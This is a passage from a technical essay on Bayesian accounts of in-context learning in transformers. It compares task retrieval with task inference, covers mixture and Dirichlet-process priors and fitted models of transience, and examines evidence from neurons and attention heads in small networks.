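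Part of the disagreement may come from the measurements. Raventós and colleagues measured the absolute distance to ridge regression, which can fall while the relative distance shifts towards retrieval. For example, a network early in training might be 5% of the way from ridge regression to retrieval, with an additional squared error of 0.50 at right angles to the line between them, in units of the squared distance between the two exact predictors. Later, it might be 15% of the way along, with the additional error down to 0.05. Its relative distance would have risen from 0.05 to 0.15, but its squared distance from ridge regression would have fallen from 0.50 to 0.07.

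The experiments also differ in length of training. The longest runs by Raventós and colleagues gave each task about 250,000 sequences at N = 4,096, just above their smaller network's threshold. The 10-million-step run with 512 urns allowed for 1.25 million sequences per urn. The comparison is rough because urns and regression vectors may need very different amounts of data, but a slow return could easily take longer than the regression runs lasted.

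The turning point's growth as N^0.47 is also consistent with a time to transience that grows faster than N. The turning point is when the forecasts begin to move away from ridge regression, and the time to transience is when they are halfway to retrieval. If both trends held in one setting, the time between these two points would increase quickly as the list grew.

The urn results make it hard to treat the threshold as a permanent boundary in general, but the evidence for linear regression is less complete. If the return is merely slow, the break in the scaling of the turning point still needs an explanation, and the obvious way to look for one is to measure both distances in much longer runs above the threshold. The question may have no practical answer for very long lists, because retrieval and inference then give nearly the same forecasts and differ little in training loss, and the return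 could take longer than anyone is able to train.

### The value of a prior in bits

Feder and Urbanke drew new parameters for every sequence, so their networks had no long list of parameters to memorise. In the coin experiment, training on the biases 0.2 and 0.8 instead of evenly spread biases lowered a network's total loss over 256 predictions by 2.293 bits. The corresponding difference between the exact predictors was 2.290 bits.

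The formula for the cost of estimating a parameter gives almost the same number once we include its constant. Let a coin of bias θ produce n tosses. Under the uniform prior, only biases near the observed frequency contribute much to the probability of the sequence. Their contributions form a bell curve with a standard deviation of about √(θ(1−θ)/n), and the area under it is the height times √(2πθ(1−θ)/n). The uniform prior's loss therefore exceeds that of the best-fitting bias by

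$$\tfrac12\log_2\frac{n}{2\pi\,\theta(1-\theta)} .$$

The best-fitting bias has an unfair advantage, because it is chosen after the tosses. On average it beats the true bias by ½ log₂ e, or 0.72 bits. Subtracting this gives the expected cost of not knowing θ:

$$\tfrac12\log_2\frac{n}{2\pi e\,\theta(1-\theta)} .$$

Each test sequence has 257 tosses. The first is given, and the loss is computed on the other 256. With n = 257 and θ = 0.8, the formula gives 3.28 bits. Subtracting the 1 bit needed to identify one of two listed biases leaves 2.28 bits. Leaving out the first toss doesn't change this result, because both predictors give it a probability of 1/2.

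The approximation is thus 0.01 bits below the value for the exact predictors. Feder and Urbanke computed the gaps for the networks and for the exact predictors on the same sequences, so an unusual run of tosses shifts both gaps together. This makes the agreement between the gaps more impressive than the standard errors alone suggest.

This agreement is still about a total, and the two networks' errors could cancel in the difference. Feder and Urbanke also compared each network with its own exact predictor at a range of biases and sequence lengths, and found that both networks followed their predictors throughout, which makes such cancellation unlikely.

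### Rows that inform one another

A prior for a coin only has to describe one number. Feder and Urbanke used chains of 64 symbols to test whether a network can also learn how the rows of a transition matrix are related. In their shared-base source, each sequence has its own base distribution, in which some symbols are much more common than others. Every row of the matrix is a random variation of that distribution, so a symbol that has often followed A is also more likely to follow B, even if B has not occurred before.

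The networks learned to use this, which explains their gain of 0.793 bits over a uniform forecast when predicting what follows a symbol that has just appeared for the first time. As a control, Feder and Urbanke trained networks on chains with a uniform base, where other rows give no information about which symbols are likely to come next. There the gain was less than 0.0005 bits. The networks therefore carried information between rows only when the training source made this useful, rather than simply predicting common symbols regardless of the source.

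In another test, Feder and Urbanke changed the chain partway through a sequence. The network had trained on symbols that each stand for a pair of coordinates, and each coordinate has its own transition matrix. After 256 symbols, they replaced one or both matrices without resetting the network. If the network behaves like the exact predictor for an unchanging source, replacing both matrices should add twice as much loss as replacing one. By this rule, replacing both should have added 0.345 bits at the 1,024th symbol, and it added 0.350. The network thus came close to the exact predictor even though the source had changed, contrary to that predictor's assumption.

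The agreement was less close when a network had only two layers. The table gives the excess loss per symbol over the exact predictor, with one figure for each of two training runs where Feder and Urbanke report both:

| Training source | Two layers | More layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs of coordinates, known encoding (largest gap) | 0.124 | 0.044 and 0.049 |
| Uniform base (largest gap) | 0.087 | 0.037 and 0.041 |
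| Pairs of coordinates, hidden encoding (after 1,024 symbols) | 0.105 and 0.096 | 0.002 and 0.002 |
| Mixture of three families (after 4 symbols) | 0.020 and 0.019 | 0.005 and 0.003 |

The larger networks have four layers, except those for the hidden encoding, which have eight layers and were trained on more sequences. For the shared-base source, eight-layer networks with more training came within 0.007 bits of the exact predictor at every length tested up to 64 symbols.

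The hidden encoding shows most clearly what a small network misses. Each of 16 symbols stands for a pair of coordinates, but the assignment changes with every sequence, so the network must infer from the context which symbols belong together. After 1,024 symbols, the excess loss over a forecaster given the chain is 0.038 bits for the exact predictor and 0.124 bits for the count formula, which treats all 16 rows as independent and adds 1 to each count. The two-layer networks reached 0.143 and 0.134 bits, slightly worse than the count formula, while the eight-layer networks reached 0.040.

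The training sequences for all these networks came from the same prior, but on this measure the two-layer networks did no better than a predictor that uses the wrong prior for this source, a Dirichlet prior on independent rows.

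## Priors that combine listed tasks with a continuous distribution

A learner who has seen N tasks, and knows nothing else about where tasks come from, may next face an old task or a new one, so a sensible prior gives both possibilities some probability. Retrieval would be the right predictor if the learner knew that the next task would come from the training list, and inference would be right if the learner knew the distribution behind the list and expected a fresh draw from it.

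### A mixture of the two predictors

Suppose a prior gives probability ω to the list as a whole and spreads the remaining 1 − ω over all tasks, using the Dirichlet distribution. Write P_R and P_I for the probabilities that retrieval and inference assign to the entire context. Under the combined prior, the context has probability ωP_R + (1 − ω)P_I, and the posterior predictive is

$$p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t})=\omega_t\,p_R(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t})+(1-\omega_t)\,p_I(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t}),\qquad \omega_t=\frac{\omega P_R}{\omega P_R+(1-\omega)P_I} .$$

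The weight ω_t shifts towards whichever predictor has forecast the context better so far. For the coin tosses 1, 1, 0, 1, the list of biases 0.2 and 0.8 gives the context a probability of 0.0544, and the uniform prior gives it 0.05. If the two start with equal weights, the weight on the list rises only to 0.52. The forecast probability of another 1 is then 0.718, between 0.765 from the list alone (retrieval) and 0.667 from the uniform prior alone (inference).

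With equal starting weights, the mixture gives every context at least half the probability that the better predictor gives it. Halving a probability adds one bit of log loss, so

$$-\log_2\!\big(\tfrac12P_R+\tfrac12P_I\big)\;\le\;\min\big(-\log_2P_R,\,-\log_2P_I\big)+1 .$$

The extra bit is a limit on the total, however long the context, for the same reason that identifying one of N listed tasks costs at most log₂ N bits. For the two coin priors, the expected extra losses over 256 tosses are:

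| True bias | List of 0.2 and 0.8 | Uniform prior | Equal mixture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 1.0 bits | 3.3 bits | 1.7 bits |
| 0.6 | 39.6 bits | 3.0 bits | 4.0 bits |
| 0.5 | 70.6 bits | 3.0 bits | 4.0 bits |

Training on a fixed list still favours pure retrieval, but only very slightly, because every training sequence comes from a listed task. A mixture that reserves only 0.1% of its prior for novel tasks has a loss at most 0.0014 bits higher than pure retrieval on a whole training sequence. On a novel ten-state chain, its total loss is at most 10 bits higher than that of inference. A network that weighted the two predictors by the context could therefore keep its ability to handle novel tasks with almost no increase in training loss.

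Retrieval's lower training loss explains why a network would acquire retrieval, but not why it would lose inference, so transience needs a further explanation. Perhaps keeping both and choosing between them takes capacity that the network can use elsewhere. Transformers can learn this kind of choice when training rewards it, as Feder and Urbanke's networks did with a mixture of three families of chains.

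### Learning how often new tasks appear

The mixture requires choosing ω in advance. With a Dirichlet process, which extends the Dirichlet distribution to infinitely many possible outcomes, ω is instead calculated from the tasks seen so far. Its parameters are a base distribution G₀ over tasks and a positive number c, which measures how strongly the learner expects new tasks.

To see how it works, divide the space of tasks into a finite number of regions. The process treats the regions as the faces of a die with unknown probabilities and gives region B a pseudo-count of c G₀(B). If n tasks have arrived so far and n_B of them fell in region B, the usual count formula gives the probability that the next one falls there:

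$$\frac{n_B+c\,G_0(B)}{n+c} .$$

This holds for every division of the space, however fine. So the next task repeats earlier task m with probability n_m/(n + c) and is a fresh draw from G₀ with probability c/(n + c). Here n_m is the number of times task m has occurred. If c is 1 and a learner has met nine coins, four with bias 0.2 and five with bias 0.8, the next coin has bias 0.2 with probability 0.4, bias 0.8 with probability 0.5, and a bias newly drawn from G₀ with probability 0.1.

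The number of distinct tasks a learner has seen matters less here than how often they recurred. The probability that ten encounters bring ten different tasks is about 1 in 3.6 million if c is 1, but 0.96 if c is 1,000. A learner who is unsure of c should therefore treat ten different tasks in ten encounters as strong evidence that the next task will also be new, but a million encounters with the same ten tasks as evidence that the next will be one of those ten.

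Park and colleagues' experiment used nearly 14 million training sequences. After that many, a learner with c = 1 that has identified every training chain assigns a probability of about 1 in 14 million to the next sequence coming from a new chain, which puts inference 24 bits behind retrieval at the start. But over 400 symbols from a new chain, retrieval loses roughly 200 bits or more and inference about 95, so the evidence favors inference by much more than 24 bits. The learner would therefore switch to inference well before the end of the context, despite its strong prior for old chains.

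### Task groups that move

Each listed task is a single point, and a context can change its weight but not its position. Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, replace these points with groups of similar linear regression tasks. Their prior is a mixture of Gaussians, one for each group m, with centre w_m and variance τ² for each regression coefficient.

The posterior is again a mixture of Gaussians with the same number of groups. Conditioning on the context moves each group's centre to a ridge estimate that is shrunk towards w_m instead of zero, with penalty σ²/τ² when the noise has variance σ². It also multiplies each group's weight by the probability of the context under that group. The prediction uses the average of the moved centres under the new weights.

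Both earlier predictors are special cases. As τ² shrinks to zero, the penalty becomes so strong that the centres cannot move, and the formula becomes retrieval from a list of centres. A single group centred on zero gives ordinary ridge regression. (Raventós and colleagues' model of imprecise memorisation has the same form, with one group for each listed vector.)

A one-dimensional example shows the two effects in order. Take two equally likely groups with centres at −1 and 1, τ² = 0.01 and σ² = 0.25. The true weight is 0.3, every input is 1, and the targets average exactly 0.3:

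| Examples | Weight of the group at 1 | Its moved centre | Estimate | Squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 10 | above 0.999 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 100 | above 0.999 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | above 0.999 | 0.32 | 0.32 | below 0.001 |

The first example mostly changes the groups' weights, which Lin and Lee call task retrieval. Later examples mostly move the groups' centres, which they call task learning. The odds between two groups eventually stop growing, because every group has some probability near the true task weight, and they approach the ratio of the groups' prior densities there. By then the choice of group no longer matters, since all the centres have moved to nearly the same place.

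The error in the table rises before it falls. Lin and Lee prove that this "early ascent" occurs when the groups are narrow enough and the group that best fits the first examples predicts worse than the prior average does. They offer it as an explanation for a 2020 result for GPT-3 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Accuracy was 76.2% with no examples, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several. Xie and colleagues had attributed the dip to the distracting format of the prompt, and the accuracies alone are consistent with both explanations.

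A more direct test used GPT-4 in 2024. The prompts contained examples of an altered form of addition, and Lin and Lee scored the answers against both ordinary addition and the altered rule:

| Examples | Error, ordinary addition | Error, altered addition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 75.0% | 100.0% |
| 1 | 36.2% | 98.3% |
| 2 | 33.9% | 95.9% |
| 4 | 49.3% | 60.5% |
| 8 | 79.3% | 24.4% |
| 16 | 85.1% | 16.8% |

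One or two examples made GPT-4 use ordinary addition more often, even though the examples followed an altered rule. More examples then taught it the altered rule. The theory predicts this order, but so does a purely discrete prior that lists both rules and gives ordinary addition a much higher probability. Reweighting the two rules would be enough to produce the whole table, so the experiment doesn't show that any centre moved.

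The theory also predicts that wrong labels will affect a model's predictions once the prompt contains enough examples. Earlier work had found that random labels worked almost as well as correct ones in prompts of up to 32 examples. Lin and Lee found that with longer prompts, the error rate with random labels eventually rose in models such as Mistral 7B and Llama 2. Their theorems assume linear tasks, noise-free examples and a perfectly trained predictor, so they apply to language models only by analogy.

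For any positive τ², the groups form a continuous prior, so the total loss from not knowing the task grows without bound, even for a task exactly at a group's centre. The narrow groups reduce that loss only at the start.

### Weights that change during training

The priors so far describe what happens within one prompt. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* applies Bayes' rule to training itself, treating retrieval and inference as two hypotheses about what the network should compute. The approach is "rational analysis", a method from cognitive science that explains behavior as the best response to a problem under limited resources. Training supplies evidence for one predictor or the other, and the network's forecast is their average, weighted by the posterior probabilities:

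$$p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t})=v\,p_R(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t})+(1-v)\,p_I(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t}),\qquad v=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}} .$$

The log odds η in favour of retrieval depend on the number of training steps S and the number of tasks N:

$$\eta(S,N)=\gamma\,S^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(N)\;-\;\ln 2\,\big(K_R(N)^{\beta}-K_I^{\beta}\big) .$$

In the first term, ΔL is the average loss of inference on the training sequences minus that of retrieval. It is positive for any finite list, so training always adds evidence for retrieval. An ideal Bayesian learner would add the same amount at every step. Networks learn less efficiently, and their loss usually falls with training time S roughly as S^(−α). Adding up contributions of this size over S steps gives a total proportional to S^(1−α). If α is 0.5, for example, four times as much training gives only twice as much evidence.

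The second term is the prior. K_R and K_I are the complexities of the two predictors, ideally measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes each one. A predictor of complexity K has a prior probability proportional to 2^(−K^β). Retrieval needs the whole list, so its complexity grows with N, whereas the program for inference doesn't depend on N. The exponent β accounts for the difference between a program's length and how hard it is to implement in a transformer.

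Early in training, the complexity term dominates and favours inference. The evidence term grows with S and eventually outweighs it, so inference is transient and gives way to retrieval. A longer list of tasks delays this shift because it makes retrieval more complex and reduces its advantage in loss.

The derivation is less well supported than the formula. It defines the effective amount of training data by dividing by a predictor's average loss. If each of the two predictors had its own divisor, multiplying by its loss would cancel that divisor, and the evidence term would vanish. The formula avoids this by using a single constant γ for both. Since γ is fitted, the formula can fit well even if the derivation is wrong.

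### How well three parameters fit

The experimenters fitted α, β and γ to the networks' forecasts, without using the networks' weights. They fitted separate values for each of 72 combinations of setting, feed-forward width, context length and task dimension. Each combination covers 11 training runs with different list lengths, with checkpoints at many stages of training. They used 80% of these checkpoints for fitting and the remaining 20% to check the fit.

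For next-symbol forecasts, the mean R² was 0.97 in linear regression, the mean agreement was 0.92 in classification, and the mean rank correlation was 0.97 for urns. The predicted weight v had a correlation of 0.98 or 0.99 with the measured relative distance in all three settings. The comparison of v with relative distance is more informative because retrieval and inference give nearly the same forecasts in a long context from a listed task, so even a wrong weight would fit the forecasts well in that case.

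The model uses three parameters for a whole map, far fewer than Park and colleagues' method, which needs separate weights at each point. Removing any of the three made the fit clearly worse. The fitted β also falls exponentially as the feed-forward layers get wider, in line with the finding that larger networks return to retrieval sooner. But the held-out points lie on the same grid as the fitted ones, so they mainly test interpolation. The model also doesn't cover the earliest part of training, before the network resembles any average of the two predictors.

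Setting η to zero gives the time to transience:

$$S^*(N)=\left[\frac{\ln 2\,\big(K_R(N)^{\beta}-K_I^{\beta}\big)}{\gamma\,\Delta L(N)}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)} .$$

If K_R is proportional to N and ΔL stays constant, S* grows as N^(β/(1−α)), which is faster than linear only when β exceeds 1 − α. In fact ΔL declines as N grows, which makes S* grow faster. For urns with eight types of ball and contexts of 128 draws, not knowing the urn adds about 13 bits to the loss of inference, but it adds at most 6 bits to the loss of retrieval with 64 urns and 9 bits with 512. Retrieval's advantage therefore falls from about 7 bits per context to 4. As the number of urns grows further, the advantage approaches zero and the time to transience approaches infinity.

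The measured times mostly followed the predicted curve, but the last two points deviated from it because the networks moved towards retrieval more slowly than expected. With a constant learning rate, networks often stopped partway, although the model predicts that they eventually reach retrieval. Gradually lowering the rate did not always fix this. In one regression setting, it worked with a warm-up of 500 steps but not with one of 5,000.

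### Evidence from the prompt

The weight v is fixed once training stops. It is the same for the first symbol of a prompt and the last, and the same for a listed task and a novel one. The appendix that turns the posterior odds into forecasts keeps it that way. This is where the model differs from the mixture prior, which would start with v and update it as the prompt arrives:

$$\frac{v_t}{1-v_t}=\frac{v}{1-v}\cdot\frac{P_R(x_{1:t})}{P_I(x_{1:t})} .$$

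The difference is large enough to measure. Suppose v is 0.5 in a network trained on 256 urns. Over 128 draws from a listed urn, the total log-likelihood is about 5 bits higher under retrieval than under inference. This should raise the weight on retrieval from 0.5 to about 0.97, but the hierarchical model keeps it at 0.5.

On novel tasks, the fixed weight causes a lasting error. Suppose the listed biases are 0.2 and 0.8 and the true bias is 0.6. After a long context, retrieval gives a forecast of 0.8 and inference gives about 0.6. Their equal average is about 0.7, which loses 0.033 bits per toss indefinitely. This loss would disappear if the weights were updated using the context.

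The published fits use only sequences from listed tasks, so they can't show which description is better for novel tasks. But Park and colleagues found that fixed weights slightly overestimated their networks' errors on novel chains, which suggests that the prompt has some influence. Researchers could measure this influence by comparing the relative distance early and late in a prompt, separately for listed and novel tasks.

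### What counts as complexity

Kolmogorov complexity can't be computed exactly, so *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* estimates it with file compression. The experimenters compressed each predictor's Python code, along with any stored table of tasks, using four standard programs and took the smallest file. The compressed table's size is a reasonable guide to how retrieval's complexity grows with N, but not to how difficult each calculation is for a transformer.

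This caused a visible failure in three classification conditions with 16-dimensional items. With short lists, the two programs had almost the same compressed size, but the networks behaved much more like the retrieval predictor. The experimenters multiplied the code size of the inference predictor by 5 in those conditions, which gave a good fit. They describe the correction as a heuristic and call the complexity measure a crucial limitation.

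Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, measure the complexity of the trained network instead. Their measure, the local learning coefficient, is an effective number of parameters. It is low when many small changes to the trained weights leave the loss almost unchanged.

Their formula comes from a theory of Bayesian inference over network weights. With n training samples, let Δℓ be retrieval's advantage in loss and Δλ its additional complexity. The log odds in favour of inference are approximately

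$$\Delta\lambda\,\ln n-\Delta\ell\,n .$$

The complexity term grows here, but only logarithmically, so the loss term eventually exceeds it. With Δℓ = 0.01 and Δλ = 50, the change comes at about 54,500 samples. Halving Δℓ delays it to about 117,000, slightly more than twice as many. In the three-parameter model, with α = 0.5, halving ΔL would quadruple the delay.

Carroll and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on lists of up to 32,768 regression tasks. Networks with at most 128 tasks ended training with predictions close to retrieval, and those with 362 or more ended close to ridge regression. Networks with 16 to 128 tasks came close to ridge regression before approaching retrieval. The pattern also appeared when the researchers combined the predictions of all the networks throughout training and extracted the main directions of variation, without specifying either predictor in advance.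 The second direction correlated with the difference between retrieval and ridge regression.

The measured complexity of the retrieval networks rose with N and passed that of the ridge networks at about the list length where transience began, as it should if the explanation is right. Above 32 tasks, however, it stopped rising, possibly because the networks had not fully memorised the list. The coefficient is defined only for actual networks, so Carroll and colleagues could not compute it for the exact predictors, and their predictions are qualitative. Their formula also implies that retrieval always eventually replaces ridge regression. They leave open why networks with long lists never left ridge regression during training.

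### Bits for the context and bits for the list

Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, also connect in-context learning with simplicity, but they consider the complexity of the models a learner finds from the examples in its context. Their argument uses prequential coding, which compresses data one item at a time. The sender and receiver use the same learner, which predicts each item from the previous ones, and a good code uses −log₂ p bits for an item of predicted probability p. The total code length is exactly the log loss of next-symbol training. A learner with low loss over many tasks therefore compresses their data well, which requires it to find simple models that fit after only a few examples.

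The main experiment compared two versions of the same network, one trained to predict a new example and the other to predict an example already in the context. The second objective rewards only fitting past data. A narrow connection between the context and the output prevented copying. The first version generalised better from short contexts, and the two were equally good with long ones. After 15 examples of a noisy curve, the second version fitted unnecessarily complicated polynomials.

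In this argument, training reduces the complexity of the model inferred from the context. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* cites the result as support for a trade-off between loss and complexity in training, but there the complexity is that of the predictor the network has learned. The two measures can rank retrieval and inference in opposite orders. Retrieval uses fewer bits than inference to encode a context from a listed ten-state chain, but it also requires storing the list of matrices. Elmoznino and colleagues acknowledge this storage requirement, since a complete code must also describe the learner.

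A learner that minimised total description length would switch to retrieval once the bits saved on training sequences exceeded the bits needed to store the list of matrices. At ten bits for each of its 184,320 free entries, the list of 2,048 matrices takes about 1.8 million bits. Retrieval saves at least 84 bits on each training sequence, so the learner would switch after about 22,000 sequences, or 170 training steps. Park and colleagues saw no noticeable retrieval even after about 108,000 steps. With 64 matrices, the switch should come after about five steps by the same calculation, but it began after about 1,000.

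Real networks therefore keep using inference hundreds of times longer than this simple calculation predicts. The parameters α, β and γ account for the difference. They describe limits on learning, but the experimenters set them by fitting the behavior to be explained, so the good fit is not independent evidence that those limits exist.

### Supplying a prior through examples

All of these models fix the prior before the prompt begins, as does Müller and colleagues' method, which requires retraining to change the prior. In *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026) train a transformer that can receive a prior in its context. The context starts with 20 complete datasets, each from a different task drawn from the same prior. The target dataset follows, and special markers separate the parts.

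In the basic experiments, each task has eight regression weights, drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean μ and variance 1. All 21 tasks in a context share the same μ, which is drawn uniformly from −8 to 8 for each context. To predict well from a few target examples, the network has to infer μ from the earlier datasets and use it as the prior mean for the new task.

Each earlier dataset contains 50 examples with a noise standard deviation of 0.5, enough to determine its weights closely. Twenty tasks with eight weights each therefore give 160 near-direct observations of μ, enough to estimate it to within about 0.08. A predictor that estimates μ from these datasets should do almost as well as one that is given μ.

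Zhu and colleagues compared the network with a hierarchical Bayesian calculation using Markov chain Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that becomes exact as the number of samples grows. They gave this calculation the same datasets and the correct form of the prior and likelihood. In linear regression, when μ was in the training range, the network closely matched the calculation at every target length and had negligible KL divergence from the forecast based on the true prior.

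Here the network's training prior is a distribution over priors, and its support is also limited. It gives zero probability to values of μ outside the range from −8 to 8, so the exact hierarchical calculation can never infer such a value, whatever the 20 datasets contain. For priors with μ outside this range, the network was closer than that calculation to the correct forecast when target examples were few. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that the network extrapolates between priors. Like the networks that match ridge regression after training on a finite list of tasks, it did better outside the support of its training prior than the exact predictor for that prior.

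## Recovering a network's prior from its weights and outputs

A network that uses retrieval has to store its training chains, while one that uses bigram inference only needs a rule for turning counts into forecasts. Researchers have looked for stored chains in the weights of small transformers, and have also tried to reconstruct a network's prior from sequences it generates. The second approach is more practical for a large language model. Nobody can list all the tasks such a model was trained on, so nobody knows which ones to look for in its weights.

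### Training chains in the neurons

Park and colleagues examined the feed-forward part of their networks' second and last layer. Each of its 256 neurons adds a fixed vector, scaled by the neuron's activity, to the network's internal state. The researchers passed each vector on its own through the network's output stage to get a probability distribution over the ten symbols. If a network had stored one row of a training matrix in one neuron, that neuron's distribution should match the row.

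They picked 100 rows at random from the training matrices and found the neuron with the smallest KL divergence from each row. They then did the same for chains that the network had never seen. They also compared the stationary distributions of the original and reconstructed matrices. The average divergences were:

| Network | Rows, listed chains | Rows, novel chains | Stationary, listed chains | Stationary, novel chains |
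| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N = 4 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| N = 64 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| N = 2,048 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.22 |

A network with random weights scored 0.34 for rows and 0.30 for stationary distributions.

One of the 256 neurons will resemble almost any row by chance, so the useful figure is the difference between listed and novel chains. For rows, this difference is 0.08 with four chains, 0.02 with 64 and 0.01 with 2,048. Only the network with 2,048 chains was still using bigram inference at the end of training. The reconstructed matrices for N = 4 looked much like the originals. For N = 64, the most probable transitions were mostly right but the probabilities were wrong, and for N = 2,048 the matrices were almost uniform.

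The method can miss a stored list because it examines one neuron at a time. Four chains have 40 rows, which fit easily into 256 neurons, but 64 chains have 640 rows, too many for each to have its own neuron, and 2,048 chains have 20,480. Park and colleagues therefore also added up the outputs of the most active neurons, weighted by their activity, and found that longer lists required more neurons to reproduce the correct row. They take this as a sign that the network spreads its representations over many neurons. But a network that computed its forecast from counts might also need many neurons, so the result doesn't show that the longest list is stored in the weights.

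Comparing two points in one training run avoids this problem. In a run with transience, Park and colleagues found neurons that matched particular transitions when bigram retrieval dominated but not when bigram inference did. The list and the number of neurons were the same at both times, so crowding can't explain the difference. I think this is the best evidence from the weights that the move from inference to retrieval involves storing individual chains.

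### Whether the list fits in the weights

A network needs to store only a pseudo-count for inference, but a list of 2,048 ten-state matrices takes about 1.8 million bits at ten bits per entry. The standard network has about 100,000 weights, so each would have to hold about 18 bits of the list. That seems hardly possible when the same weights also have to encode the rest of the network's computation.

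But retrieval can work with fewer than ten bits per entry. A context of 400 symbols contains about 95 bits of information about its chain, which is enough to reduce the count formula's excess loss to 0.12 bits per symbol. An ideal code could therefore store each matrix to the same accuracy in about 95 bits, and the whole list in about 195,000 bits, or about two per weight. Even with matrices this coarse, retrieval would have an average excess loss of at most about 0.15 bits per symbol over 400 symbols from a listed chain, compared with 0.24 for inference. So the size of the list alone doesn't rule out retrieval at N = 2,048, although training would have to find a very efficient code.

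Results with narrower feed-forward layers also suggest that storage space is only part of the explanation. Cutting the standard network's feed-forward weights from about 65,000 to about 4,000 only halved the threshold for bigram inference, from 64 chains to 32. If the threshold depended only on how many chains fit in these weights, it should have fallen to about four. Wider feed-forward layers clearly favour retrieval, but perhaps they do so partly by helping the network learn the chains faster.

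### How attention counts transitions

Both bigram algorithms need transition counts, which a transformer gets from its attention layers. In each of these layers, every position takes a weighted average of information from itself and earlier positions. The network computes the weights from what the positions contain and how far apart they are.

Edelman and colleagues show how two such layers can estimate a row of a transition matrix. The first layer copies each symbol into the next position. The second layer compares the current symbol with these copies, gives equal weight to every position where they match, and averages the symbols at those positions. In the sequence A B B C A B C A B B C A, the final A matches the copies stored at positions 2, 6 and 9, and all three positions contain B.

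An induction head is an attention head that finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and favours the symbols that followed them. Edelman and colleagues call their version a statistical induction head because it averages over all the occurrences. They trained two-layer transformers on chains with two or three states and found attention patterns like those in the construction. Copying the previous symbol helps little until the second layer can use the copy, and they trace the sudden improvement during training to the two layers aligning.

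This mechanism alone doesn't produce the count formula. Attention weights sum to one, so the average gives the observed frequency n_ij/n_i, which is 1 for B in this example. The count formula gives 0.67, and computing it also requires the number of matches, which averaging discards. Edelman and colleagues' networks came close to the Bayesian optimum. But with three states, the prior's weight is only about 8% after 100 symbols, so a low loss is weak evidence that a network adds exactly 1 to each count. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that the Edelman study assumes unlimited data and doesn't examine how robust the model is to changes in the prior.

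An imprecise attention head would do some smoothing automatically. Suppose it gives each matching position 36 times the weight of any non-matching position. After 400 symbols with 40 matches, the other 360 positions together weigh as much as ten matches, which is equal to the flat prior's ten pseudo-counts. After 100 symbols with ten matches, the other 90 positions weigh only as much as 2.5 matches, but the prior still adds ten pseudo-counts. The head also pulls the forecast towards the symbols' frequencies in the context rather than towards equal probabilities, as the flat prior does. Some other part of the network would have to correct both errors.

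Feder and Urbanke propose that the feed-forward layers do this. In their account, attention selects and adds up the relevant evidence, and the feed-forward layers learn the function that turns it into a forecast. That function depends on the prior, so the pseudo-count would be in the feed-forward weights. They suggest this as a design to test and have not looked for it in a trained network. Other arrangements must be possible, since Edelman and colleagues mainly studied transformers without feed-forward layers.

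Feder and Urbanke do have evidence from forecasts that networks learn to use earlier continuations only when it helps. They trained one four-layer network on ordinary sequences and another on sequences whose symbols were shuffled after the first, which makes it impossible to learn which symbols follow which. They then tested both on ordinary sequences. For one group of chains with informative transitions, the first network's loss after 64 symbols was 0.263 bits lower than the second's. Exact Bayesian calculations with and without the order of the symbols gave a difference of 0.262 bits. When the order carried no information, the first network did slightly worse than the second, as the theory predicts.

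Retrieval needs the transitions in a different form. The logarithm of a listed chain's likelihood is

$$\log L_m=\sum_{s=2}^{t}\log T_m[x_{s-1},x_s] .$$

Every transition in the context enters this sum with equal weight, whatever its first symbol. Bigram inference uses only the transitions out of the current symbol. The second layer should therefore attend to selected positions for inference and evenly to the whole context for retrieval. Park and colleagues found this change in a network with one attention head per layer, trained on 64 chains:

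| Training step | Dominant algorithm | First layer attends to | Second layer attends to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 189 | Unigram inference | Most of the context | Most of the context |
| 855 | Bigram inference | The previous symbol | Symbols that followed earlier occurrences of the current one |
| 110,133 | Bigram retrieval | The previous symbol and partly the current one | Most of the context, almost evenly |

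At the last stage, the first layer can combine two neighbouring symbols into a pair, and the second layer can add up evidence from all the pairs. The attention pattern fits the formula well. However, unigram inference also produces evenly spread attention, so the second layer's pattern is informative only together with the first layer's. During the transition between two algorithms, the attention maps were close to an average of the maps before and after it.

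Park and colleagues also changed the input so that each token represented the last transition as well as the current state. The network no longer had to assemble pairs, and the unigram retrieval phase disappeared. This supports the idea that unigram retrieval normally comes first because single symbols are easier to count. The researchers did not test whether altering the attention patterns directly would change the forecasts, and they describe the attention maps only as consistent with their algorithms.

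The maps also suggest a possible reason why networks lose inference when they acquire retrieval. A single head can't attend selectively and evenly at the same time, so in this network the two algorithms compete for it. But networks with 16 heads go through much the same phases, so a shortage of heads is unlikely to be the main cause. It isn't known whether those networks still contain an unused inference mechanism after they switch to retrieval, and Park and colleagues suggest looking for one.

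### Sampling a network's implied prior

*What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* uses a method called predictive Monte Carlo to estimate a network's prior without examining its weights. The network continues a prompt by repeatedly sampling the next symbol from its own forecast. The researchers then estimate the task from the completed sequence, as if it were real data. Repeating this many times gives a distribution over tasks, which estimates the network's posterior for that prompt. If the prompt is empty, the distribution estimates the prior.

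The two coin priors show why this works. Before the first toss, a prior on the biases 0.2 and 0.8 and a uniform prior both give heads probability 1/2, so this forecast can't distinguish them. But long sequences sampled under the two-bias prior end up with about 20% or 80% heads. Under the uniform prior, every share of heads is equally likely.

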